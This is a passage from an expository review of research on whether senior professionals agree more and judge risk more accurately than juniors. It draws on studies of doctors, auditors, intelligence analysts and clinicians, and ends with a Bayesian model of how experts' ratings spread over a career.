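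In the clot study the gap between levels was modest, and with no confidence intervals for the kappas, some of it could be chance. The 2010 results also make it harder to say what the seniors had learned, because the hospital introduced the compulsory form in July 2009 and by the following May the interns had used it for about as long as the third-years. Any advantage the seniors had probably came from general clinical knowledge, such as recognising which conditions make a blood thinner dangerous. The 2010 kappas for agreement on those conditions were 0.54 in the first year of training, 0.57 in the second and 0.65 in the third.

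The residents agreed less about how to prevent a clot than about a patient's risk of one. The 2010 kappas for their choice of prevention (walking, compression devices on the legs, a blood thinner or some combination) were only 0.33, 0.36 and 0.39.

One resident accounts for most of the much larger Norwegian gap of 0.27. That resident answered "need more information" for 31 percent of the referrals, compared with 1.5 to 16 percent for the other five raters. Agreement between this resident and the individual consultants was 0.36 to 0.43. For the other two residents it was 0.60 to 0.71, about the same as agreement among the consultants. Because each group had only three people, one cautious resident made residents as a whole look unreliable.

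The cautious resident may have been right. Many referrals left out the patient's score on the standard scale of consciousness, and none mentioned a blood test that the national guideline recommends for some patients. Raters filled such gaps with assumptions, writing, for instance, that the injury had presumably happened the same day. If the consultants shared more of these assumptions, they would have agreed more often without necessarily being right about which scans were needed. Kjelle and colleagues did not follow up what the scans showed.

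The hip study had more raters and a significant difference between the traumatologists and the residents, yet even the traumatologists agreed weakly, although Win and colleagues had simplified the classification to two categories and given everyone the same explanation beforehand. The task resembles a risk rating because the doctor has to predict movement. An unstable fracture is one where the muscles will tend to pull the fragments apart, and the raters had to judge this from a single front-view film projected for 30 seconds. Win and colleagues would improve or abandon any classification whose kappa does not exceed 0.8, and no group in the table meets that standard.

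Senior doctors agreed better on the wrist fractures overall but still struggled with the borderline type, greenstick fractures. Kappa for these was around 0.5 at every level of seniority, and there was no fracture that all 12 doctors called greenstick on both occasions. Junior registrars put fewer fractures in the harmless buckle category and more in categories that call for follow-up, which Randsborg and Sivertsen interpret as trainees protecting themselves. The experienced doctors agreed that 65 fractures were buckles, but the hospital had given those patients a total of 72 clinic visits and 34 X-ray examinations, which the two researchers thought better classification and supervision could have avoided.

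### Where seniority did not help

Randsborg and Sivertsen asked the same doctors to sort the same films again three months later, in a new order. Comparing the two readings shows how consistent each doctor is, and so how much occasion noise their judgements contain. The average kappa between a doctor's first and second readings was 0.66 for junior registrars, 0.79 for senior registrars and 0.74 for consultants. On the second reading, the senior registrars also agreed with one another more than the consultants did, at 0.72 against 0.67.

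The consultants may have been less consistent because they deal with children's wrist fractures less often. At this hospital, junior registrars treat most of these fractures under the supervision of senior registrars, while consultants see them only occasionally, when on call. The most consistent of the 12 was a senior registrar with 49 months' practice in fracture care, who scored 0.86. The consultant with more than 200 months scored 0.63, and only a beginner with less than six months did worse. Two of the four consultants were as consistent as the better registrars, so the dip comes from the other two, and a different four might not have shown it. Still, it is plausible that a doctor who rarely uses a set of categories will apply them less consistently, whatever their rank.

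A chest X-ray study from India is a stronger exception. Sharma, Howdekar and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Interobserver Reliability in Diagnosing and Staging Lesions of COVID-19*, asked five doctors to score 145 films from 1 (normal) to 5 (diffuse lung damage). Rating severity is closer to judging risk than sorting fractures is. An emergency medicine resident and an intern agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 (weighting gives partial credit for near misses). A senior emergency physician with 20 years' experience agreed much less with the two of them, with kappas of only 0.25 and 0.26.

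The two most senior doctors also agreed little with each other. The emergency physician and a radiologist with 15 years' experience had a kappa of 0.21, about the same as the 0.215 between the senior radiologist and a radiology resident. The study had only one person at each level in each department, so it tells us little about seniors or juniors in general, but it does show that two doctors with long careers can use the same scale differently. The close agreement between the two juniors doesn't prove skill, since each had a kappa of only about 0.3 with the senior radiologist.

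### Auditors and the reach of a written rule

Auditing also has written rules and formal training, and auditors routinely rate risk. For example, they assess control risk, the risk that a company's own checks will fail to prevent or detect a serious error in its accounts. They often rate it as low, medium or high.

Research on whether experience changes such judgements has given mixed results, and Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, offers a reason. In an earlier experiment by Ashton and Brown, auditors with one, two, and three or more years of experience judged the quality of a company's payroll controls. They agreed closely whatever their experience, and nearly all gave most weight to separation of duties, the principle that no single employee should control every stage of a payment. Auditing courses and firms teach that principle early, so first-year auditors already knew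 it and further experience made little difference.

The experimenters also gave the auditors only the relevant facts. Bonner argues that inexperienced people have particular trouble finding the facts that matter, so an experiment that supplies them may hide a real difference between levels. The clot study has the same weakness, because its trainees read prepared summaries and did not examine patients.

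In Bonner's own experiments, managers with around five to seven years' experience and staff with about two years assessed two kinds of risk. Staff auditors assess control risk routinely but have had little or no training in the other kind, the risk that broad comparisons of a company's figures will miss an error. This second kind was the only one where the managers' extra knowledge helped them both choose the relevant evidence and weigh it. Bonner measured performance, not agreement, but the result fits the payroll study in that extra experience matters most where juniors have not yet been trained.

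Agreement that appears to come from seniority can also come from shared local experience. Time in an office and time under the same manager usually rise together, but Meixner and Welker (1988) separated them in a study of staff in a state auditor's office. Agreement increased with the time staff had worked under the same audit manager, but not with their time in the office. The hospital studies on clots, hips and wrists each recruited doctors from one institution, so their seniors may also have shared local habits as well as a profession. The Norwegian radiologists came from several hospitals, which makes their consultants' agreement better evidence of a common professional standard.

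Written rules produce less agreement when they leave room for choice, as they do in judgements of materiality. An error in a company's accounts is material if it is large enough to influence the people who rely on them, so judging materiality means judging severity. In *The Impact of Materiality*, Brennan and Gray describe the usual rule of thumb, under which an error above 10 percent of profit is material, one below about 5 percent is not, and the auditor uses judgement in between. Several of the studies they review found that auditors lacked consensus about materiality despite this rule.

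One problem is that auditors can apply the same percentage to different quantities. When the energy company Enron corrected its accounts, its reported 1997 profit of $105 million fell by $51 million, or nearly half. The corrections included adjustments that the auditors had proposed at the time but dropped as immaterial. Enron had taken large one-off charges that year, so an auditor who measured the error against "normal" earnings would have got a much smaller percentage.

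Auditors also have two accepted ways of adding up errors. Suppose a company overstates its expenses by $10 million a year for three years, and only amounts of $30 million or more count as material. An auditor who looks at each year separately finds no material error, while one who keeps a running total finds one in the third year. In an experiment by Nelson, Smith and Palmrose that Brennan and Gray review, auditors required clients to correct an error when the method in use made it look larger. Two auditors of equal seniority could therefore follow the rules and reach opposite conclusions.

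No later outcome shows whether a materiality judgement was correct. Davis and Solomon point out that, without outcomes, people can judge an auditor by how justifiable the reasoning was. This probably pushes auditors towards cut-offs their colleagues and reviewers would accept, and so towards agreement, whether or not those cut-offs serve investors well.

*The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks* (2000) compares auditors' estimates of how often errors occur in accounts from three industries with the recorded frequencies. In manufacturing, auditors who were closer to the consensus were also more accurate, whatever their experience. In natural resources this held only for auditors with more than 12 months in the industry, and in banking only for those with more than 36 months. Auditors with less experience in these two industries relied on a mental shortcut.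 People who share a shortcut can agree without being right, so agreement among these less experienced auditors was a poor guide to accuracy.

### Training without the years

If agreement comes from shared rules and corrected practice, novices should be able to reach it without a long career. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) tested this with four doctoral students of physical therapy who had never assessed the risk of bias in a clinical trial. The assessor reads a published trial and rates several features of its design, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, as having a low, unclear or high risk of distorting the result. The assessor mostly compares the report with written criteria, so the task is about as close to classification as to risk rating.

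The researchers randomly assigned two students to each kind of training. All four heard the same one-hour lecture. The minimally trained pair then received a handbook chapter and an article as optional reading. The other pair received detailed written instructions for this type of trial, went through them with an experienced assessor, and practised on ten papers, discussing their ratings with the assessor after the fifth and tenth. The whole programme took about eight hours. Each student then independently rated 56 trials of treatments for knee pain.

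The intensively trained pair reached weighted kappas between 0.93 and 1.00 across the features, while the minimally trained pair reached between 0.00 and 0.38. With only four students, one careless person could have lowered all of the second pair's scores, as one resident did in Norway. But that would not explain the first pair's near-perfect agreement, and da Costa and colleagues note that earlier studies had generally found low agreement on this tool. Eight hours of the right practice seems to have improved these students' agreement more than several years of training did for the doctors in the table, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

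Both pairs in the experiment had the lecture and access to the general rules, so those alone were not enough. Similarly, the five doctors in the chest X-ray study had all read the article defining the scoring scale before the first round of scoring, but they still disagreed. The senior radiologist then held one online class to explain the signs behind each score and answer questions. When the doctors scored the same films again, agreement between the senior radiologist and the radiology resident had risen from 0.215 to 0.61. The senior radiologist's agreement with the emergency physician, who had 20 years' experience, rose from 0.21 to 0.57, a larger gain than with the emergency resident (0.28 to 0.52) or the intern (0.30 to 0.50).

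Sharma and colleagues had no control group, and they judged the class by agreement with the person who taught it. That agreement should rise after a class even if the teacher reads films badly. The gains were also uneven. The radiology resident's agreement with the three emergency doctors reached only about 0.3, and the senior emergency physician's agreement with the two juniors was still 0.33 and 0.36.

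The clot study suggests that using a form every day does not improve agreement about risk if nobody corrects the ratings. After a year of compulsory use, agreement about risk was still 0.51, even though the second group had a larger share of senior residents. Agreement about treatment rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The hospital's computer may explain the difference, because it displayed a reminder when the treatment a doctor ordered did not match the risk level entered, but not when the risk level itself was wrong. This explanation is only likely, since the two groups consisted of different residents rating different cases.

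In the same study, the share of risk ratings that matched the reference answers rose from 65 to 78 percent, while agreement, measured by kappa, did not change. Some of that rise may come from the reference answers, because one of the researchers decided them alone for the first set of cases and a group of hospital clinicians decided them for the second. Under-treatment fell from 22 to 6 percent, but over-treatment rose from 7 to 16 percent.

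The design of the categories can matter more than the seniority of the people using them. Kreder and colleagues, cited by Randsborg and Sivertsen, tested a classification of adult wrist fractures and found a kappa of 0.68 for its 3 types, 0.48 for its 9 groups and 0.33 for its 27 subgroups. That drop is larger than any gap between seniority levels in the table above. Todoric and colleagues cite a study in which five reviewers using a simpler clot-risk form agreed almost perfectly with one another, and hospital-acquired clots fell by 40 percent. Using fewer categories can therefore raise agreement considerably, but it may lose information the profession needs. One scheme for children's fractures reached a kappa of 0.70 partly by combining buckle and greenstick fractures, which doctors need to manage differently.

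Even very good training can leave people agreeing on the wrong answer. In the bias experiment, two experienced assessors used the same written instructions as the two intensively trained students, and their joint verdicts were the reference. One of these assessors had also trained the students. The students agreed perfectly with each other (kappa 1.00) on whether the people measuring patients' results knew which treatment each patient had received, but their agreement with the experienced assessors on this question was 0.41.

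## Learning from outcomes: when experience improves risk judgement

A supervisor can correct a trainee only towards the supervisor's own view, but outcomes can reveal errors that both of them make. If patients whom a ward rates as low risk keep developing blood clots, the ratings are too low even if every doctor on the ward agrees with them. Whether senior people judge risk better than juniors therefore depends a good deal on how soon and how clearly they learn the outcomes of the cases they rate.

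### Two conditions for trusting experience

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose intuition usually works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a common position in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They treat intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a stored pattern that provides the answer.

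An expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that some cues go with later events, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Researchers found that some of them could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using. Some of those signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

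Kahneman and Klein say that predictions of share prices and long-range political forecasts both fail the first condition, so there are no regularities to learn, even with decades of practice. If public information could show how a share will do, the price would already reflect it. Large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee.

Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill. Medical risk ratings can also affect the outcomes they predict, because doctors act on them. If a patient rated as high risk gets a blood thinner and has no clot, the doctor cannot tell whether the rating was wrong or the drug worked.

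Clear feedback does not always change people's confidence. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school's statistics showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, yet he still felt sure of his judgement each time he met a new candidate. A senior person's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether their work has met the two conditions.

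### Which tasks produce good experts

The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) attributed the difference to the tasks rather than the people. The good performers mostly judge things that don't change while they are assessing them, whereas the poor performers mostly predict what other people will do. The good performers also do similar tasks repeatedly, can break a problem into parts, and find out whether they were right.

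Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. It is a problem for any organisation that gives its seniors the final say on everything, since neither the seniors nor the people who watch them work can easily tell which tasks they are skilled at.

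Burgman and colleagues point out that the public can attribute a weather forecast to the person who made it and see within days whether it was right. A forecaster who often gives a 70 percent chance of rain can soon count how many of those days were wet. Forecasters predict temperature and rain well, but hail, which is much rarer, less well.

Experience may also help most with moderately structured problems. Spence and Brucks (1997), in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts*, expected the gap between experts and novices to be widest for these problems and narrowest for those with very much or very little structure. In their experiment on a moderately ill-structured problem, the experts chose fewer but more useful pieces of information than the novices. Their judgements were also more accurate and agreed more closely with one another.

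### Senior and junior intelligence analysts

Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the experts who perform poorly, but the best evidence that seniority improves accuracy comes from a group of them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In the internal versions of reports written between March 2005 and December 2011, the analysts gave each unconditional forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

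Two subject specialists from outside the division then checked what had happened. They coded separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both coded, and agreed on 90 percent of those 50. Of 1,943 forecasts with numbers, 1,562 were worded clearly enough for a definite yes or no. Mandel and Barnes dropped 48 of these because teams had written them or some data were missing, and analysed the remaining 1,514.

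They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For each possible cut-off for calling an event likely, the curve plots the share above the cut-off among events that happened against the share above it among events that did not. The AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

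Suppose an analyst gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.4 to three events that happened, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two that did not. Pairing each event that happened with each one that did not gives six pairs. The analyst ranked five correctly, with only the 0.4 and the 0.6 in the wrong order. The AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, here 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five probabilities would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order. A forecaster can therefore have a high AUC and still state probabilities that are much too low.

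The AUC was 0.940 for all 1,514 forecasts, 0.951 for senior analysts and 0.909 for juniors. If seniority made no difference, a gap at least this large between seniors and juniors would arise by chance about one time in 40 (p = 0.025). Given one event that happened and one that did not, seniors rated the wrong one as more likely about 5 times in 100, and juniors about 9 times.

The analysts as a whole were underconfident, and their experience had no significant effect on how underconfident they were (p > 0.15). Events they rated at 75 percent happened closer to 90 percent of the time. Underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 12.7 percentage points. When the researchers replaced each probability with a more extreme one on the same scale, so that 75 became 90 and 25 became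 10, the gap fell to 4.6 points.

This combination makes sense if the analysts learned from the outcomes they could see. An analyst who follows a region will notice whether its president won an election. To learn calibration, the analyst would have to go back over hundreds of forecasts and count how often the 75 percent ones came true, and intelligence organisations seldom keep that count. Mandel and Barnes suggest that, without it, analysts follow a norm of caution because they must defend their judgements to managers and officials. Such a norm would affect both juniors and seniors.

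The gap between seniors and juniors is less certain than the p value suggests. The study compared seven senior analysts with ten juniors, and two people were in both groups because they became senior during the period. The statistical test treated all 1,514 forecasts as independent, although many came from the same person and some probably concerned related events. One or two exceptional analysts could have produced much of the difference. The public dataset for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* includes the experience category for each forecast, but its description lists no analyst identifiers, which readers would need to check this.

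Seniority was also partly a judgement. Analysts with more than four years in the unit generally counted as senior, but Barnes adjusted this for people who had held similar jobs or had long experience of living or travelling in their region, so the senior group combined years of practice with specialism. Seniors also wrote 68 percent of the forecasts, and the researchers compared AUCs by one characteristic at a time. If the seniors' forecasts were easier on average, that would explain some of their advantage.

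However, the review process probably hid part of the real difference between junior and senior analysts. Analysts normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting, and each forecast then went to the analyst's manager, who had the final say. The junior analysts' forecasts in the database therefore include improvements made by senior colleagues.

### Are the Canadian forecasts comparable with others?

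Mandel and Barnes contrasted their result with Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, in which experience had no effect on accuracy. The Canadian forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. To get the 76 percent they split the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between each probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

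Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. For the Canadian forecasts the sum was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074, and the 76 percent is 0.182 divided by 0.240. Some papers, including *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. A 75 percent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0625 on the Canadian scale and 0.125 on the doubled scale.

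In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers (2014) replied by questioning whether the two studies were comparable. Tetlock's experts had done worst on long-range questions, often five years or more ahead, while 59 percent of the Canadian forecasts ran for less than six months and 96 percent for less than a year. His experts also answered anonymously, whereas the Canadian analysts were personally accountable. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, with time frames like the Canadian ones, Tetlock and Mellers' best teams scored about as well as the analysts.

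Tetlock and Mellers also objected that nobody knows how hard the Canadian questions were. A forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather hardly changes, can score better than a more skilful one in St Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were nearly certain and right. Experts labelled 55 percent of the questions "harder", but only after the events, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they were. Tetlock and Mellers also pointed out that a Brier score penalises a missed catastrophe no more than a false alarm with the same forecast error, so an analyst whose only mistake was about a world war would still have an excellent score.

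None of this bears directly on the comparison between seniors and juniors, who worked in the same unit, under the same accountability and on similar time scales, but it does affect what that comparison can show. Tetlock's null result and the Canadian positive result come from different tasks, so both can be right. Experience may help with forecasts a few months ahead, where analysts soon learn the outcome, but not with forecasts five years ahead.

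The Canadian researchers later tested whether their analysts' accuracy came from easy questions. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that they could translate into numbers. If the questions were easy, the near-certain forecasts should have discriminated best, but they discriminated less well than the others. The main judgements in each report, which presumably covered the most important questions, were as accurate as the rest. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this work and again found high accuracy and underconfidence. They added that much of the accuracy disappears if readers interpret the analysts' verbal terms in their own way. The abstracts of the two later papers do not mention seniority,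 so the evidence for a difference between senior and junior analysts still comes from the 2014 data.

### Years of experience in political forecasting

Tetlock's project ran from 1984 to 2003. In *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he reports that 284 experts made 28,000 predictions about political and economic events. The experts included officials, professors and journalists. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, but barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33 percent chance.

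Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. Neither years of experience nor working within their own specialism separated the better forecasters from the worse ones.

The experts beat undergraduates by a wide margin, but Kahneman and Klein, discussing the same research, note that the experts did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Both can be true if basic knowledge of the world helps a lot and further expertise helps little, at least on long-range questions. Any gain from experience would then come early, before the career stages that most comparisons of juniors and seniors cover.

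*Tackling Tetlock* (Econlib, 2005) argues that Tetlock made experts look worse than they are by leaving out questions on which they had reached a solid consensus. Including those questions would have widened the gap between experts and the public, who often do not know the consensus. It would probably have had little effect on the comparison by years of experience, since junior members of a profession learn the consensus during their training.

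### Clinicians and the accuracy of prediction

Researchers have studied the link between experience and accuracy most often in mental health. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined 75 studies in which 4,607 clinicians made diagnoses, forecasts of how patients would fare or other psychological judgements. Clinicians with more clinical or educational experience were more accurate, but the difference was small, averaging 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12).

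Spengler and colleagues describe this as an increase in accuracy of almost 13 percent, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. If less experienced clinicians made 47 correct judgements in 100 and experienced ones made 53, that would be a 13 percent increase and an effect of about this size. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen experienced clinician will be more accurate than a randomly chosen less experienced one about 53 percent of the time. The effect was about the same across the kinds of study the researchers compared, so the meta-analysis does not identify a type of clinical judgement in which experience greatly improves accuracy.

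Another meta-analysis helps to explain why the gain is small. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, collected 31 studies in which judges saw a set of cues about each case, such as test scores or features of a biopsy, and predicted an outcome that the researchers knew. Leaving out a term that is usually small, accuracy in such a study breaks down into three factors:

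accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between judgements and outcomes. Predictability is how well the best weighting of the cues could have predicted the outcome. Knowledge is how closely the judge's own weighting matches the best one, and consistency is how steadily the judge applies it. A judge with knowledge of 0.8 and consistency of 0.8 on a task with predictability of 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.32 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). Perfect knowledge and consistency would raise it only to 0.5. The regularity of the environment, in Kahneman and Klein's terms, corresponds to predictability in this formula, and feedback can mainly improve knowledge.

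Experts in these studies judged about as accurately as students. The average correlation between judgement and outcome was 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students, or 0.47 and 0.46 after correction for measurement error. The experts were more consistent (0.83 against 0.71) but scored lower on knowledge (0.57 against 0.69). Experience had apparently made their judgements more consistent without improving how they weighted the cues.

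The comparison is rough because the experts and students mostly judged different things. The experts' tasks were less predictable on average (0.68 against 0.77), which alone would lower their accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues also excluded every study that gave judges feedback during the task, arguing that managers and physicians seldom get it in daily life. Their result therefore applies to experts judging written cases without feedback, a setting where Kahneman and Klein would expect experience to help little.

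### Violence on psychiatric wards

Several of the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected dealt with predicting violence, a risk rating in the strict sense. In one, 15 psychologists and 15 psychiatrists read case material on 40 male psychiatric patients and predicted who would be violent in the first week after admission. Their predictions correlated 0.12 with what happened. Five social workers who did a similar task reached 0.18, and 14 students reached 0.24. In a prison study, psychologists and case managers predicted violence over six months, with a correlation of −0.01. These samples are too small to show that students are better than psychiatrists, but they give no sign that professional experience helped.

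A later study, *The Relationship Between Level of Training and Accuracy of Violence Risk Assessment* (Teo and colleagues, 2012), found a clear advantage for experience. It compared the admission risk ratings of 151 patients who had assaulted staff at a county hospital with those of 150 comparison patients. Medical Xpress' *Simple tool helps psychiatry residents ID* (2012) reports an AUC of 0.70 for attending psychiatrists, who have finished their training, and 0.52 for residents, who have not. The residents' ratings were barely better than chance. If ratings follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.70 in two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, well above the figures from the written cases.

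The difference may come from who collects the evidence. In the earlier studies, every judge received the same 19 facts about each patient. On a ward, the doctor has to decide what to ask and what to look for, and Bonner's work on auditors suggests that inexperienced people find this especially hard. Clinicians have offered the same explanation for ratings on the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy that they complete from interviews and files. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Clinical Experience May Affect The Predictive Validity of the PCL-R* accepts that experience is generally only very weakly associated with accuracy, but suggests that the PCL-R is different because scoring it takes skilful questioning, and experienced clinicians may know better what information to collect.

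Teo and colleagues' other finding supports this account. They estimated that residents could have reached an AUC of 0.67 by using the clinical part of the HCR-20, a structured checklist for judging the risk of violence. Experienced psychiatrists would not have gained much from it, according to Psychiatric News (2012). If the checklist can replace most of the advantage of experience, much of what experienced psychiatrists had learned was presumably which signs to notice.

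Attending psychiatrists may also have learned from outcomes, since ward staff soon hear about an assault. The study can't separate this effect from that of longer training, or from the possibility that people with poor judgement are less likely to become attending psychiatrists. It also covered only one hospital, and the researchers chose about as many violent patients as non-violent ones. This balance does not distort the AUC, but on a typical ward, where most patients never assault anyone, a rater with an AUC of 0.70 would raise many false alarms for each correct warning.

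### Peer regard and accuracy

In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, peers gave higher scores to people with longer experience. To see whether those people were also more accurate, the researchers asked each group five to ten factual questions whose answers the participants could not yet have known, all from the group's own field. They measured how far each person's best guess was from the truth and correlated this error with the peer scores. A negative correlation means that people with higher scores were closer to the truth.

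The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the participants discussed the questions and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. None was statistically significant, so Burgman and colleagues conclude that one cannot identify the accurate people in a group by their status.

Status and accuracy may still be weakly related. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so even a fairly strong correlation could miss significance, and one of −0.441 among 20 people fell just short of the 0.444 required. Four of the six correlations were negative before discussion, and five of the six were negative afterwards. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18 in both rounds, which means status would account for about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because luck affects accuracy scores based on only five or ten questions, and this weakens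 any correlation. Status would still be a poor basis for choosing one expert over another.

In the workshop on frog ecology, the correlation between status and error was 0.19 before discussion and −0.47 after it. Several of the most experienced people improved a great deal once the group clarified what the questions meant and heard other opinions. With 13 participants, this could be chance, or the experienced people may have known more than their first answers showed.

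The Great Barrier Reef study that found no clear difference by title also found none by age, type of employer or previous work as an adviser. There was some evidence that the 54 participants who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who had published nothing. In Tetlock's study, by contrast, better-known experts tended to be less accurate.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones

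| Judgement | How seniority was measured | When the outcome becomes known | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the Middle East and Africa | Mainly years in the unit | Mostly within a year | AUC 0.951 for seniors, 0.909 for juniors |
| Assaults on hospital staff | Stage of training | During the hospital stay | AUC 0.70 for attending psychiatrists, 0.52 for residents |
| Mental health and psychological questions | Clinical or educational experience | Often late or never | d = 0.12 in favour of experience |
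| Written cases in many fields | Professional or student | No feedback during the study | Correlation 0.37 for experts, 0.40 for students |
| Long-range political and economic events | Years of experience | Often after five years or more | No difference by experience |

The two clearest gains from seniority come from work in which outcomes arrive fairly soon and are hard to mistake, such as who won an election or whether a patient attacked a nurse. The gains are small or absent where the outcome comes years later or the expert never hears of it. This pattern follows from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and it also fits Larrick and Feiler's view that learning from experience requires immediate and accurate feedback on a predictable task.

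The pattern comes from comparing studies that differ in more than feedback. None of them gave feedback to one group of experienced people and withheld it from another. The intelligence analysts and psychiatrists also collected their own evidence and made their judgements as part of their job, knowing that colleagues might hold them to account. Judges who read prepared profiles for a researcher did neither. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap, and the table has too few rows to separate their effects. Quick feedback also doesn't improve every aspect of a judgement. The senior Canadian analysts were better than the juniors at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but just as underconfident.

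Many of the risks that organisations most want senior people to judge are rare, and feedback on rare harms is weak even when it is immediate. Suppose a safety reviewer has approved 300 projects over a career and none has led to a serious accident. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000 per project, the chance of a clean record is 99.7 percent. If the risk is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 74 percent. The reviewer can therefore learn little from the clean record about which risk level is correct, although one may be acceptable and the other not.

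## Private experience: why senior experts can drift apart

Two safety reviewers who trained together will have read the same textbooks and guidelines, which are common information that everybody in the profession has. Over the next twenty years they will handle different projects, and one may see a leak that nearly causes an outbreak while the other never sees anything go wrong. This experience is private information, and because of it the two can rate a new project differently even when both reason well.

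Longer careers do not always push people further apart, because experience also makes each person's own evidence more reliable. In *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998) worked out how the two effects combine for stock analysts forecasting a company's earnings. Their algebra applies equally well to experts who rate a risk.

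### How the spread rises and then falls

The precision of a piece of evidence is one divided by the variance of its error, so evidence with an error variance of 0.25 has a precision of 4. In the model, all the experts share common information that points to a value m, with precision h. Each expert also has private evidence that points to a value z. This is the true value plus an error unrelated to anybody else's, and its precision is s. The best estimate weights each kind of evidence by its precision:

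rating = (h × m + s × z) / (h + s)

All the experts have the same m and are judging the same true value, so their ratings differ only because their private errors differ. Those errors have a variance of 1/s. Each expert multiplies the private evidence by the weight s / (h + s), and multiplying something by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. The spread is therefore

spread = [s / (h + s)]² × 1/s = s / (h + s)²

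The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up, so each expert's expected squared error is 1 / (h + s).

If the common information from textbooks has a precision of 1, and each case an expert handles adds 0.05 to their private precision, then the textbooks add as much precision as 20 cases.

| Cases handled | Private precision (s) | Weight on own cases | Spread | Expected squared error |
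|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Beginners with no cases of their own all repeat the textbook, so they agree perfectly. After 20 cases, people trust their own experience enough for its quirks to affect their ratings. After 80 they trust it more, but each has seen so many cases that the quirks largely average out. The spread is widest when an expert's own evidence carries as much weight as the common information (s = h). In a field where the textbooks carry the weight of 1,000 cases and a career brings 300, the spread would still be growing when people retired, but the ratings would never differ much because the textbooks were already close to the truth.

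Experts who have seen five cases agree with each other as well as experts who have seen 80, but their expected squared error is four times as large. The intraclass correlation (ICC) would differ between the two groups if the common information were just a base rate, the same for every case. It would then be s / (h + s), which is 0.20 after five cases and 0.80 after 80. The less experienced group's ratings hardly differ between cases, like those of the invented juniors who rated almost everything 3.

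Barron and colleagues define "consensus" as h / (h + s), the share of the expected error that the experts have in common. It measures how much experts rely on shared evidence, not how close their ratings are, and it falls from 0.80 to 0.20 between five cases and 80.

When outcomes are known, a researcher can also work backwards to h and s from the spread of the ratings and the squared error of the group's average rating. For five raters with a spread of 0.16, the squared error of their average would be about 0.67 if each had handled five cases and 0.07 if each had handled 80.

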